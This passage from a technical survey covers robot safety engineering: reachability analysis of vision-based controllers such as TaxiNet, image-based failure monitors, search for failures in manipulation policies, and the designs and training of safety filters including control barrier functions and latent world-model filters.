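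Manipulation remains harder. Feng and colleagues restrict every motor to its extreme settings, but they concede that dexterous manipulation needs finer control. They also draw training states from the entire state space, which becomes impractical when a task has many variables and frequent contact. Nakamura and colleagues avoid specifying such a state space by applying the discounted equation to a world model's encoding of camera images.

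## Finding the states in which a given vision-based controller fails

To find the states from which a learned policy will fail if left alone, engineers put the policy's own action π(s) in place of the maximum in the safety recursion:

V^π(s) = min{ l(s), V^π(f(s, π(s))) }.

The resulting function V^π is negative exactly on the policy's closed-loop unsafe set.

Suppose the braking robot, which moves v units per step, has a policy that holds its speed until the distance x is 4 or less and then brakes. From x = 7 and v = 3, it reaches x = 4 at speed 3, and braking then takes it to 1, −1 and −2. If it had braked at once, it would have stopped at x = 1. At the starting state, V is therefore 1, but V^π is −2. For whole-number distances, the two sets compare as follows.

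| Speed | Unsafe set | Closed-loop unsafe set of the late-braking policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x below 1 | x below 1 |
| 2 | x below 3 | x below 3 |
| 3 | x below 6 | every x |

At speed 3 the robot needs 6 units to stop but never brakes before x = 4, so it crashes from any starting distance. V^π only evaluates what the policy would do anyway, so unlike V, it supplies no fallback policy.

### Rendering an image at every grid state

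For a vision-based controller, π(s) stands for a chain of steps. The state determines the image, a network turns the image into an estimate or a waypoint, and a conventional controller turns that into an action. Nobody has a formula for the first step, but a grid solver doesn't need one because it uses the policy's action only at the grid points. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) place a virtual camera at every grid state in a photorealistic simulator, render the image, pass it through the controller and store the resulting action. They then solve for the tube and look for common features in the images from states inside the tube.

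Chakraborty and Bansal's running example is the taxiing Cessna, whose vision-based controller is called TaxiNet. The grid covers 150 metres of a runway at Grant County International Airport, with states 22 centimetres apart across the runway and 1.5 metres apart along it. The aircraft fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline. To separate vision errors from steering limits, they also compute the tube for an ideal controller that receives the exact position and heading. This tube lies inside TaxiNet's, and the network causes the failures that start from states between the two boundaries.

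Many of these states lie near the edges of the runway, where an aircraft pointing outwards has little of the runway in view. The tube is also larger to the right of the centreline, because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from that side. Another large group of failures occurred 110 metres along the runway, where the network mistook a painted side marking for the centreline in the morning images and the aircraft followed it off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft stayed on. At night the marking was too dark to cause this mistake, and the aircraft succeeded from the same starting state. Further along, darkness hid the centreline itself, so the tube was larger there at night.

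The other case is a wheeled robot that crosses an office towards a goal without a map. Its state has five variables, two for position and one each for heading, forward speed and turning speed. A network predicts the next waypoint from the camera image, the two speeds and the goal, and a planner computes a smooth path to it. Chakraborty and Bansal compute a *reach-avoid tube*, the set of states from which the robot reaches the goal without a collision. They count every other state as a failure, including those from which the robot hits nothing but never reaches the goal.

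The robot clipped table corners and chair legs when it started close to them, where the furniture blocked much of its view. It tried to pass through gaps too narrow for its 40-centimetre base. It also drove into a glass door through which the floor was visible, and into one wall. After Chakraborty and Bansal recoloured that wall to match another, the network placed its waypoint correctly.

| | Taxiing aircraft | Indoor robot |
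|---|---|---|
| Grid states | 1 million | 24 million |
| Time for the whole analysis | 6.5 hours | 6.5 days |
| Estimated time to simulate a run from every grid state | 67.5 days | about 11,000 days |

The analysis needs one image per grid state, whereas a simulated run needs a new image at every step. However, an engineer who only wants to find some failures doesn't have to simulate a run from every grid state. Random simulation found the runway-marking failure once in 145 runs on average, or about 15 minutes of computing at six seconds per run. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) likewise reports that uniform sampling finds most failing trajectories, and its procedure uses more computationally intensive calculations only for the cases that sampling doesn't resolve. The tube is worth computing when one needs to classify every state, for instance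 to label training data.

### From the tube to a monitor that uses only images

The tube cannot serve directly as a monitor, because the aircraft's exact state is unknown during operation and nobody has computed a tube for that day's light on that runway. Gupta and colleagues therefore use tubes to label images, and train a classifier that needs only the image. They computed 12 tubes with a horizon of 8 seconds, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and clear or overcast sky. For each combination they drew 20,000 random states, rendered the images, and labelled an image as dangerous if its state lay inside the tube. This gave 240,000 labelled images without manual work. Training a standard image classifier on them took about an hour.

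They tested the classifier at 5 pm, a time of day absent from its training data, at the three training airports and at two new ones, Newark and San Francisco. Its recall, the share of dangerous images that it flagged, was between 90.3% and 97.4%, and was lowest at San Francisco. In clear weather there, the overall accuracy of 89.7% was below the recall of 90.3%, so the classifier must also have flagged more than 10% of the safe images. The flagged images included views from close to the runway's edge and views of misleading markings. The classifier also correctly flagged one scene by day and accepted it at night, when the runway lights help TaxiNet estimate the aircraft's position.

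As a fallback, the aircraft slows by 0.01 metres per second with every flagged image, and TaxiNet takes over again at the first image that the classifier accepts. In a test at Grant County, this reduced the closed-loop unsafe set from 25.75% to 18.24% of the state space. At 25 images per second, the aircraft needs 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, and this slow braking probably accounts for some of the remaining failures. However, if Gupta and colleagues again used a horizon of 8 seconds, some states may count as rescued only because the slower aircraft had not yet reached the edge when the time ran out.

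Most of the classifier's errors occurred near the boundary of the tube. Gupta and colleagues show two images that look almost the same, one from a state inside the tube and one from a state outside it. The problem can persist as the aircraft moves. Under the recursion, V^π stays constant until the closest approach to failure, so an aircraft that starts just inside the boundary tends to stay near it, where its images remain hard to classify. The classifier also missed failures on a test runway with yellow lines, which confused TaxiNet but appeared on none of the training runways.

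### Labels from prediction error and disagreement

A simpler way to obtain labels would be to mark every image on which TaxiNet's estimate is far from the truth. But the size of the error is a poor guide to whether the aircraft leaves the runway, and the steering formula helps to explain why. The controller sets the turning rate to

u = tan(−0.74 p − 0.44 θ),

where p is the estimated distance from the centreline and θ the estimated heading error. Suppose p is always 1 metre too high and θ is correct. The command is then zero when the aircraft rolls parallel to the centreline, 1 metre to one side of it, which uses up only 1 of the 10 available metres. Near the edge, the same error can delay a turn that the aircraft needs at once. A label based on prediction error is the same in both cases, whereas a label from the tube depends on where the aircraft ends up.

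Disagreement among the five versions of TaxiNet was no better as a source of labels, since networks with the same training data can share a mistake. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) also tests a third method, SCOD, which calculates how the network's output would respond to small changes in its weights and flags inputs for which this response is unlike anything in training. SCOD matched the tube better than the other two methods but missed failures in the left half of the state space.

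These comparisons consist of maps of the state space at a few thresholds. Both studies also report that a classifier trained on the prediction-error labels showed the same mismatch, but they omit its results. The maps are good evidence that the alternatives select the wrong states, but they don't show how many more misses and false alarms a carefully tuned alternative would produce.

### Neural tubes and a calibrated threshold

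On a grid, each additional environmental condition means more tubes to compute. Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained DeepReach networks that take the time of day and the cloud cover as extra inputs. They needed a separate network for each of the five runways because training a single one for all runways was unstable. The analysis took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid. The difference is small because most of the time still goes into rendering images and querying TaxiNet. The study covered only three times of day and two kinds of sky, so it doesn't show how well the approach would work with many conditions that vary continuously. Since the test labels now come from a learned tube, the recall measures agreement with that tube, including its errors.

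The study also replaces the usual 50% threshold with a conformal one, set from held-out dangerous images with a target recall of 99.5%. The monitor then raises an alarm when the classifier gives a failure probability of at least 1.9%. The calibration images show the three training runways in the morning and at night, while the test images show all five runways in the evening. The calibration and test images are therefore not exchangeable, and the conformal bound on recall need not hold.

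| Threshold | Mean recall | Mean accuracy | Accuracy at San Francisco (clear, overcast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% probability | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.8%, 82.1% |
| Calibrated on training conditions | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.3%, 70.1% |
| Recalibrated with test images | 99.5% | 87.3% | 67.0%, 64.8% |

With the calibrated threshold, recall fell short of 99.5% in five of the ten test conditions. At Newark in clear weather, the monitor missed 1.9% of the dangerous images, almost four times the permitted rate. At San Francisco it caught 99.9% of them but raised false alarms on more than a quarter of all images, so an aircraft with this monitor would often slow down unnecessarily. Recalibration brought the mean recall up to the target, but it requires labelled images from the new airport, and getting those requires computing a tube there.

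With the new monitor, the same slow-down fallback reduced the closed-loop unsafe set from 25.75% to 14.83%. In a second version, the aircraft steers by a noisy position reading, such as GPS, whenever the monitor raises an alarm. This also removed many failures, but it requires a second sensor that works when the camera images cause errors.

### Retraining and repair

The failures can also help improve the policy. Chakraborty and colleagues took images from the failing regions at Grant County and added them to TaxiNet's original training data, with the true position and heading as labels. They had to repeat these images to give them enough weight. One round of retraining made the tube 20% smaller and lowered the prediction error by 10% over 125 random runs in Atlanta, which had supplied none of the added images. However, the retrained controller did worse than the original in part of the Atlanta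 state space. It also failed where another runway merges from the right, a situation missing from the added images.

Retraining changes the policy and therefore the closed-loop unsafe set, so engineers must then recompute the tube and update the monitor. Retraining also cannot help in states from which no steering would keep the aircraft on the runway. The algorithm in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) accounts for such states. It alternates between calculating where the current controller can take the system and searching backwards for better actions, and it records regions from which it has proved that no action avoids failure. It accepts a replacement action only if the resulting motion avoids the failure set throughout the step and ends outside all recorded regions.

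### Simulator, failure set and coverage

The TaxiNet studies use one flight simulator, X-Plane, to train the network, compute the tubes and run the tests. If glare or a dirty lens changes the network's estimates on a real runway, the tube does not describe how the real aircraft behaves. Chakraborty and colleagues name a faithful simulator as a key assumption. Real images could replace the simulated ones, but collecting them would mean taking expensive hardware into dangerous states.

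Some researchers replace the simulator with a learned model that they can analyse mathematically. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) trains a network to generate the camera image from the physical state, with extra weight on the parts of the image that influence the controller. The analysis then encloses every trajectory that the combined system can take from a set of starting states, whereas a grid solver has to interpolate between its points. On four benchmarks, the enclosures were 2 to 637 times smaller than with an earlier type of image generator. The guarantee applies only to the system with the generated images, and the paper leaves extending it to the real camera for later work.

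One can also do without images and assume a bound on the estimation error. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, let an adversary choose the error e within this bound, so that the controller acts on s + e instead of s. In continuous time, the Hamiltonian becomes

H = min over d and e of ∇V · f(s, π(s + e), d).

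If the controller is too complex for an exact minimum, the method calculates the range of actions the controller could output under any permitted error and uses the worst action in that range. The resulting set of unsafe states may be too large but never too small. The late-braking robot normally stops in time from x = 4 and v = 2, but if an error of one unit makes it read x as 5, it holds its speed for one more step and crashes. The method relies on a realistic error bound instead of realistic images, and a generous bound makes many harmless states look unsafe.

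Even on a runway, the failure set depends partly on how failure is defined. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) also analyses TaxiNet, but counts it as a failure if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off course. An aircraft 9 metres from the centreline has failed in that study, while Chakraborty and Bansal still count it as on the runway. The labels and the monitor's recall depend on this definition. Training a monitor only on runway departures also does not teach it to react to a vehicle parked ahead.

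*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) reports a driving experiment on a problem similar to that of the yellow lines, where the training conditions didn't cover deployment. With perfect perception, a simulated car completed all 54 scenarios safely, but with its learned perception module it failed in 45. Adding a correction step, which compared each output of the module with the true states that earlier data had linked to such an output, prevented failure in 33 of those 45 runs. In the other 12, the car encountered a true state outside the range derived from the data.

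### Mining failures of newer manipulation policies

Recent studies of vision-language-action policies find failures by running the policy, without computing a reachable tube. A likely reason is the size of the state, which would have to include the arm's joints, the position of every object and the contacts between them.

In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) search over 25 simulator settings, including object positions, camera pose, lighting and colours. They run the policy four times in each candidate environment and score the environment by the share of runs that fail. The search favours high-scoring environments and variety among them, measured by the policy network's internal activations at the start of a run. They then fine-tune the policy on its successful runs in these environments. In simulation,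 this made three vision-language-action policies more robust than fine-tuning on environments from two simpler searches did.

An environment in which all four runs fail scores zero, because it offers no success to learn from. If the policy succeeds in one run out of five, all four runs fail 41% of the time. This scoring is sensible for producing training data, but it makes the search unsuitable for mapping the worst conditions. The search also rates whole environments, so it cannot identify the moment in a run when failure became unavoidable.

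Two other projects record individual states. *FailPoint-X* (2026) runs a fixed policy without human help and saves the full simulator state so that a person can later take over from that state. Screening left 1,805 candidate failures. A run counts as failed if it takes more than 1.5 times the average length of a demonstration, so the definition doesn't distinguish a slow robot from one that has made the task impossible. In *FLARE* (2026), a multimodal language model watches videos of failed runs and identifies when the error occurred. The simulator is then restored to that moment so that an operator can demonstrate a recovery. Both projects collect only states that a policy has reached, whereas a tube also covers states that the policy hasn't visited.

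*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) found that small changes in an object's shape can make policies fail at grasping objects, inserting parts and handling jointed objects. A physics simulator can test such changes, but scenes with people are harder to model. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) therefore uses a video generation model to predict what a robot's camera would show. In one generated scene, the robot was told to quickly grab a red block near a person's hand, and it touched the hand as it reached for the block. The researchers rebuilt their test scenes with real props and observed the unsafe behaviour that the model had predicted. This check is evidence that the predicted failures are real, but it cannot reveal dangerous behaviour that the model did not predict.

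## Overriding the policy before it reaches an unsafe state

In every control cycle, a safety filter predicts the state that the task policy's proposed action would lead to and checks whether the robot could still avoid failure from there. If not, the filter corrects or replaces the action.

For the robot braking in front of a wall, V = x − v(v + 1)/2, which is 1 at x = 7 and v = 3. If the task policy outputs an action that holds the speed, the robot would reach x = 4 with speed 3, where V is −2, so the filter rejects that action. The filter sends the braking action instead, which takes the robot to x = 4 with speed 2, where V is 1.

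Braking still works from there, so the filter will also have an acceptable action in the next cycle, which control engineers call *recursive feasibility*. Hsu and colleagues use this property to derive the guarantees of very different filters in a single theorem. The theorem requires that the check accept an action only if the fallback policy can keep the robot safe afterwards. It also requires the filter to send an action that passes the check whenever the fallback policy's own action would pass. If both conditions hold and the robot starts in a state where the fallback policy's action passes, the robot stays safe under any task policy, however badly trained.

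### Switching at a threshold

The simplest design switches between two controllers:

- if V(f(s, a_task)) ≥ ε, send the task policy's action a_task;
- otherwise, send the action a with the highest V(f(s, a)).

If disturbances are possible, the filter uses the lowest value that any permitted disturbance could produce. The threshold ε is zero for an exact V, and engineers raise it to allow for errors. Raising it preserves recursive feasibility because the safest action never lowers V, so if V is at least ε, the robot can keep it there.

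Such a filter needs V, the current state and a model that predicts one step ahead. It takes little compute to run because V is calculated beforehand. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that skips the prediction and switches when V at the current state falls to ε. This works in continuous time, where the filter can react the moment V reaches ε, but a robot that acts in steps could react too late. At x = 7 and v = 3, V is still positive, but after one more step at the same speed it is −2. Each step at constant speed lowers V by v, so at speed 3 this version would have to intervene as soon as V is below 3.

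With an exact V and ε = 0, the switching filter interferes as little as any safe filter can, but it intervenes late and abruptly. If the task policy keeps commanding a constant speed from x = 7 and v = 3, the filter brakes twice, lets the robot coast for one step, and brakes again. On a robot with many control cycles per second, the two controllers alternate rapidly, which is known as *chatter* and can make the motion erratic. Engineers can blend the two actions near the threshold, or keep the fallback policy in control for a minimum time. Wabersich and colleagues point out that a short minimum time still allows chatter, while a long one leaves the task policy little control.

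### The smallest correction under a barrier constraint

A control barrier function (CBF) makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. It is a function h(s) that is nonnegative on a chosen safe set and whose rate of decrease the filter limits:

∇h(s) · f(s, a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes under action a. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero. A common choice is α(h) = c·h, where c is a positive constant. Under this condition, h can fall quickly far from the boundary but cannot fall at the boundary, so the robot cannot leave the safe set.

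For many robots the rate of change depends linearly on the action, f(s, a) = f₀(s) + g(s)a. The filter then solves

minimise |a − a_task|² subject to ∇h(s) · (f₀(s) + g(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)),

with a inside the motor limits. This is a *quadratic program*, a squared distance minimised under linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly and reliably.

The car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared has the safety value V = x − v²/10, which can serve as h. Under acceleration a, h changes at the rate −v − (v/5)a. With c = 1 per second, the constraint becomes a ≤ 5h/v − 5. At 10 metres per second, this gives the following limits.

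| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 15 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

If the task policy commands constant speed at 15 metres, the CBF filter brakes at half strength. A switching filter would do nothing until 10 metres and then brake fully. A larger c makes the CBF filter behave more like the switching filter, but c has an upper limit on a robot that updates its action every Δt seconds. Hsu and colleagues require α(h) to be less than h/Δt, since h could otherwise drop below zero within one cycle.

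The program may have no solution if h is not a valid CBF. Suppose the designer believes the brakes can deliver 10 metres per second squared and chooses h = x − v²/20. At 8 metres from the wall and 10 metres per second, h is 3 and the constraint requires braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is more than the real brakes can deliver. Plain distance, h = x, is worse because its rate of change is −v, which the current acceleration does not affect, so the constraint cannot make the filter brake. Several valid CBFs can also conflict, for example when one requires braking for a wall ahead and another rules it out because a truck is close behind.

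Finding a valid CBF is therefore the hard part. Wabersich and colleagues call it an open research question, especially when the motors have limits. A smooth safety value function is always valid, but computing one takes the same heavy computation as reachability analysis. Functions chosen by hand take less computation but usually cover a smaller safe set.

The discrete-time version of the constraint is V(f(s, a)) ≥ αV(s), where α now satisfies 0 ≤ α < 1. With α = 0, this is the switching filter's test with a zero threshold. With α = 0.5, the braking robot at x = 9 and v = 3 has V = 3 and must keep V at or above 1.5 on the next step. Holding its speed would reduce V to 0, so this filter brakes one step earlier than the switching filter would.

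### A learned action-value function

Both designs need a model to predict where an action leads. An *action-value function* Q(s, a) avoids this by giving the lowest margin that the robot will meet if it takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards. Reinforcement learning can estimate it from experience. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, write the resulting filter, often called a *Q-CBF*, as

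minimise |a − a_task| subject to Q(s, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(s, π_safe(s)) − ε),

where π_safe is the learned fallback policy. The right-hand side uses the best value available in the current state, so the constraint limits how much of it the robot may give up in one step. At x = 7 and v = 3, Q is 1 for braking and −2 for holding the speed. With α = 0.5 and ε = 0, an action needs at least 0.5. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, developed a filter of this kind for assisting human drivers in motorsports.

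When Q is a neural network, it is not linear in the action, so the problem is no longer a quadratic program. The filter has to search for an acceptable action, for example by following the gradient of Q for a fixed number of steps, and may not find one even if one exists. The filter also depends on Q being accurate for the actions that the task policy proposes. If the training data come only from the cautious fallback policy, they contain few such actions, so Q's estimates for those actions are poor.

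### Keeping a backup plan that ends in a safe region

A filter can also work without a value function. *Model-predictive shielding* simulates the robot taking the proposed action and then following a given fallback policy. It accepts the action if the run avoids the failure set and ends, within H steps, in a *terminal set* T that is known to be safe, such as the states where the robot stands still. Otherwise it switches to the fallback policy.

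At x = 7 and v = 3, the filter blocks a command to hold speed, because the robot would reach x = 4 still at v = 3, and braking from there would take it to 1 and then to −1. If the robot brakes at x = 7 instead, it reaches x = 4 at v = 2, and further braking takes it to 2 and then to 1, where it stops.

Mootz and colleagues prove recursive feasibility for this design. If a backup run of H steps ends in T, the H − 1 steps remaining after the first still avoid failure. Adding one more step of the fallback policy brings the run back to H steps, and the run still ends in T because the fallback policy never leaves T. The proof requires deterministic dynamics and a fallback policy that depends only on the current state.

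The designer must therefore supply an accurate model, a fallback policy and a terminal set, and the computer must simulate H steps in every cycle. A poor fallback policy or a short horizon makes the filter refuse more actions than necessary. With H = 2, the filter would refuse every action that leaves the braking robot at speed 3, even far from the wall, because stopping takes three steps. An unsafe terminal set is worse, because every refusal could then lead the robot into danger. For example, standing still avoids collisions in an empty room but not in the middle of a road.

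When disturbances are bounded, the filter can check every state the robot could reach under them, as ISAACS does. This *forward-reachable set* must avoid failure and end inside T. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares model-predictive shielding with two related methods, backup CBFs and gatekeeper, by the sets of states in which each filter stays inactive. This measure is useful because a safe filter can still interfere far more than necessary.

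A *predictive safety filter* computes the backup plan itself. In each cycle it looks for actions a₀, …, a_{N−1} that

minimise |a₀ − a_task|² subject to s₀ = s, s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k), no s_k in the failure set, and s_N in T.

The filter sends only a₀ to the motors and then plans again. The robot does not have to enter T, because the plan is only a backup in case the task policy's next action is unacceptable. If the solver finds no plan in some cycle, the filter can continue with the previous plan. To allow for disturbances, engineers use a larger failure set, a smaller T and a narrower range of actions in the calculation.

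While the solver plans, the robot usually keeps carrying out its previous action. If that action was to hold its speed and the calculation takes one time step, a braking command calculated for x = 7 and v = 3 arrives when the robot is at x = 4, still moving at speed 3, and can no longer stop in time. The filter therefore has to plan from the state the robot will be in when the result is ready.

### The designs on one pendulum

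Wabersich and colleagues tested the main filter designs on a simulated inverted pendulum. The filter had to keep the angle within 0.3 radians and the angular speed within 0.6 radians per second, using a motor too weak to recover from every state. The incoming commands alternated between full torque in one direction and the other for six seconds, then an ordinary balancing controller took over.

| Filter | Preparation | Applied torque | Size of the safe set |
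|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to a linear balancing controller | Controller and a small safe set around the upright position | Strong chatter | Small |
| Switching on V | V on a grid of 101 × 201 states, about a minute on a laptop | Less chatter | Close to the largest possible |
| CBF | Quadratic function with hand-chosen parameters | Smooth | Notably smaller than with V |
| Predictive, 20 steps of 0.05 seconds | Terminal set around the upright position | Smooth | Close to the largest possible |

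All four filters kept the pendulum within its limits. The predictive filter with 20 steps changed the commands least overall, but it needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the others. Shortening the plan to two steps reduced the computation but also shrank the safe set, and this version changed the commands most. The pendulum has only two state variables, so the comparison provides little evidence of how the designs scale.

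### How a filter can prevent the task

In a manipulation experiment by Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, the way a safety filter intervened affected whether the robot could complete its task safely. A task policy picked up an open bag and spilled its contents. A switching filter prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. A CBF-style filter instead guided the gripper to a safe grasp, and the rate of safe task completion rose from 38% to 80%.

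A gentler correction does not always help, because a filter does not take the task into account. Suppose a policy has learned to drive straight to its goal and a box now blocks the way. The filter stops the robot in front of the box. In the next cycle, the camera image is almost the same, so the policy outputs the same action. The filter overrides it again, and the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal.

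This seems to contradict the principle that engineers can design the filter and the task policy separately. Hsu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which blocks only actions that leave the largest safe set, does not lower the best performance a safe robot can achieve. But their proof concerns the task policy that works best with the filter in place, and a policy trained without the filter may do much worse.

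Filters also minimise only the change to the current action, even if a larger change now would avoid many later ones. Wabersich and colleagues calculated an ideal filter for the pendulum that was given all future commands in advance. It overrode the commands during the first 1.8 seconds and could then let every later command through unchanged, including more than four seconds of full torque. A real filter doesn't have access to future commands, but a task policy can learn to anticipate when the filter will intervene.

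### Training the policy with the filter in place

During such training, the task policy proposes an action, the filter modifies it, and the policy learns from the outcome. With a perfect filter, the best filtered policy earns exactly as much reward as the best safe policy, because the filter makes every policy safe and leaves safe policies unchanged. Hsu and colleagues review earlier work that included V in the reward, which gave the policy more direct information about the filter and reduced the number of interventions.

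In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field. The first robot to reach the opponent's line wins. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a Q-CBF filter against an adversary, without reference to the game. They then trained both players' task policies with the filter in place and kept the same filter for the matches.

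The comparison methods included *early termination*, which ends a training run at a safety violation, and a *Lagrangian* method, which adjusts a penalty until violations stay within a budget. Wu and colleagues tested them both as trained and with the filter added afterwards. In a second, asymmetric game, one robot attacked a line and the other defended it until time ran out. All figures below are from simulation.

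| Method | Equal roles: wins | Equal roles: runs without violation | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: runs without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Lagrangian, filter added later | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

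In the game with equal roles, adding the filter after training made all four comparison methods safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the asymmetric game, it lowered the win rates of three of the four by 10 to 22 points and did not reduce violations for the early-termination method. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter intervenes often and disrupts their play.

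They also prove that if both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its policy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game. The proof assumes perfect filters, but the robot with the learned filter still violated a safety rule in about one run in ten. The proof also doesn't cover reckless opponents. In the simulated game with equal roles, however, the strongest opponent, reckless or not, had a win rate only 11 percentage points above its loss rate against the filtered policy, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods.

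On real hardware, the robot played ten rounds against a human in each role. It succeeded in seven rounds as attacker and seven as defender, compared with five and six for early termination. Ten rounds per role are too few to show a reliable difference. The comparison methods also ran without a filter in these trials, so the results cannot separate the effect of training with the filter from the effect of running with one.

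Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, also train the task policy through a learned filter, but theirs still gives a useful answer when no safe action exists. Its network receives the state and the proposed action and outputs a corrected action in a single pass. Written with Q as above, training minimises

|a − a_task|² + λ max{0, δ − Q(s, a)},

where δ is a safety margin and λ a large weight. If some actions have a Q of at least δ, the network learns to choose the nearest of them. If none has, the second term is positive everywhere, and the network is pushed towards the action with the highest Q, which leads to the least severe failure. For an exact minimiser, the remaining gap in Q is at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two permitted actions. The single pass was also 18 times faster than a search over 1,025 sampled actions.

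Zhang and colleagues simulated an object that could accelerate left or right and had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, while the reward was highest 2 units away. The trained system stayed safe from every start where safety was possible, and its average return was −220.6, close to the best possible controller's −219.4. When they trained the task policy without the filter's effect, the return fell to −230.5 and the safety rate to 97.5%. On a benchmark in which a car drives in circles, the same change cut the return from 19.2 to 9.0. Training a new task policy with the finished filter gave almost the original results in both tests, so one filter can probably work with several policies on the same robot.

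Training the task policy no longer requires trading reward against safety, but choosing λ still does. In the simple system, half the chosen maximum weight still kept 99.99% of runs safe, while a quarter of it kept almost none safe. The task policy's reward in that system also doesn't encourage it to stay inside the limits, so it relies on the filter remaining in place.

The largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected zone, such as the space around a person. Falling did not count as a failure. The main baseline was a conventional CBF filter that treated the robot as a point moving at a commanded velocity.

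| | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | After a push: safe runs | After a push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| CBF, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| CBF, moderate setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

In the walking test, the learned filter was as safe as the cautious CBF and matched the return of the moderate one. It had about two violations in 4,096 runs, compared with about twelve for the moderate setting. After a push, its lead over the cautious CBF was less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Its return was lower because the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected zone when it could not otherwise stay clear. A real Unitree G1 humanoid behaved the same way in demonstrations with boxes in place of a person, but Zhang and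 colleagues collected no failure statistics on it.

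## Learning a safety filter from camera images

Most of the filters described so far need a list of state variables, a model of the motion and a margin function. Engineers have none of these for a robot handling an open bag of sweets. The state would have to include the shape of the soft bag and the position of every sweet inside it, much of which the cameras cannot see. The motion model would have to describe how the gripper, bag, sweets and table push against each other. A simple distance cannot serve as the margin, because the gripper can touch the bag, tilt it slightly or slide it sideways without spilling anything.

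Toppling raises similar problems. A robot lifting a block from between two others can be allowed to push and tilt those two as long as they don't fall, so a rule against contact would make the task impossible. A simulator provides each block's tilt, but a robot with cameras has to infer it. Whether a tilting block will fall also depends on friction and contact forces that are hard to model.

A person can recognise a spill in a photograph at once. Nakamura and colleagues use this ability in their *latent safety filter*. People label images in which a failure has already happened, and a learned world model predicts how the robot's actions will change the scene. Reachability analysis then uses the labels and the world model to find earlier situations in which the failure was already unavoidable.

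### Training the world model

A world model has an encoder that turns each observation into a latent z and a transition model that predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. Engineers train the world model on recordings of observations and actions. Random movements and failed attempts are useful recordings, even though they don't show good behaviour, because the model has to learn what they lead to.

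For the simulations, Nakamura and colleagues used a *recurrent state-space model*. In the car experiment, its latent has 544 numbers. 512 of them carry a memory of earlier observations, and the model samples the other 32 from a probability distribution. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) explains that training such a model has two aims. A decoder should reconstruct the camera image from the latent, and the distribution predicted before the next image arrives should match the one that the encoder produces from that image. The spread of the prediction then reflects influences that the cameras cannot capture, such as the amount of oil on a spatula.

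The real arm used DINO-WM, a world model built on DINOv2, a pretrained image network that stays frozen. DINOv2 represents each image as 256 patches, with 384 numbers per patch. A second network learns to predict the next frame's patches from the patches of the last three frames, the arm's position readings and the actions. At 15 frames per second, three frames span about 0.13 seconds, so they can show how fast the bag is moving but not what happened earlier. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the trade-offs between freezing the image network, fine-tuning it and training one from scratch.

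### Learning the failure set from labels

A small classifier network maps each latent to a margin ℓ(z), which should be positive for safe images and negative for failures. Training minimises

average over safe images of max{0, δ − ℓ(z)} + average over failure images of max{0, δ + ℓ(z)},

where δ is a positive constant. With δ = 0.75, a safe image with a margin of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to its average, and one with a margin of 0.75 or more contributes nothing. A failure image with a margin of 0.5 contributes 1.25. If δ were zero, a network could reach zero loss by outputting zero for every image.

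For the real arm, one person labelled 1,300 recordings by marking the frame in each where the spill became visible. This took about 2.5 hours, or roughly seven seconds per recording. The labeller did not have to judge whether a spill was about to happen, which is much harder to see.

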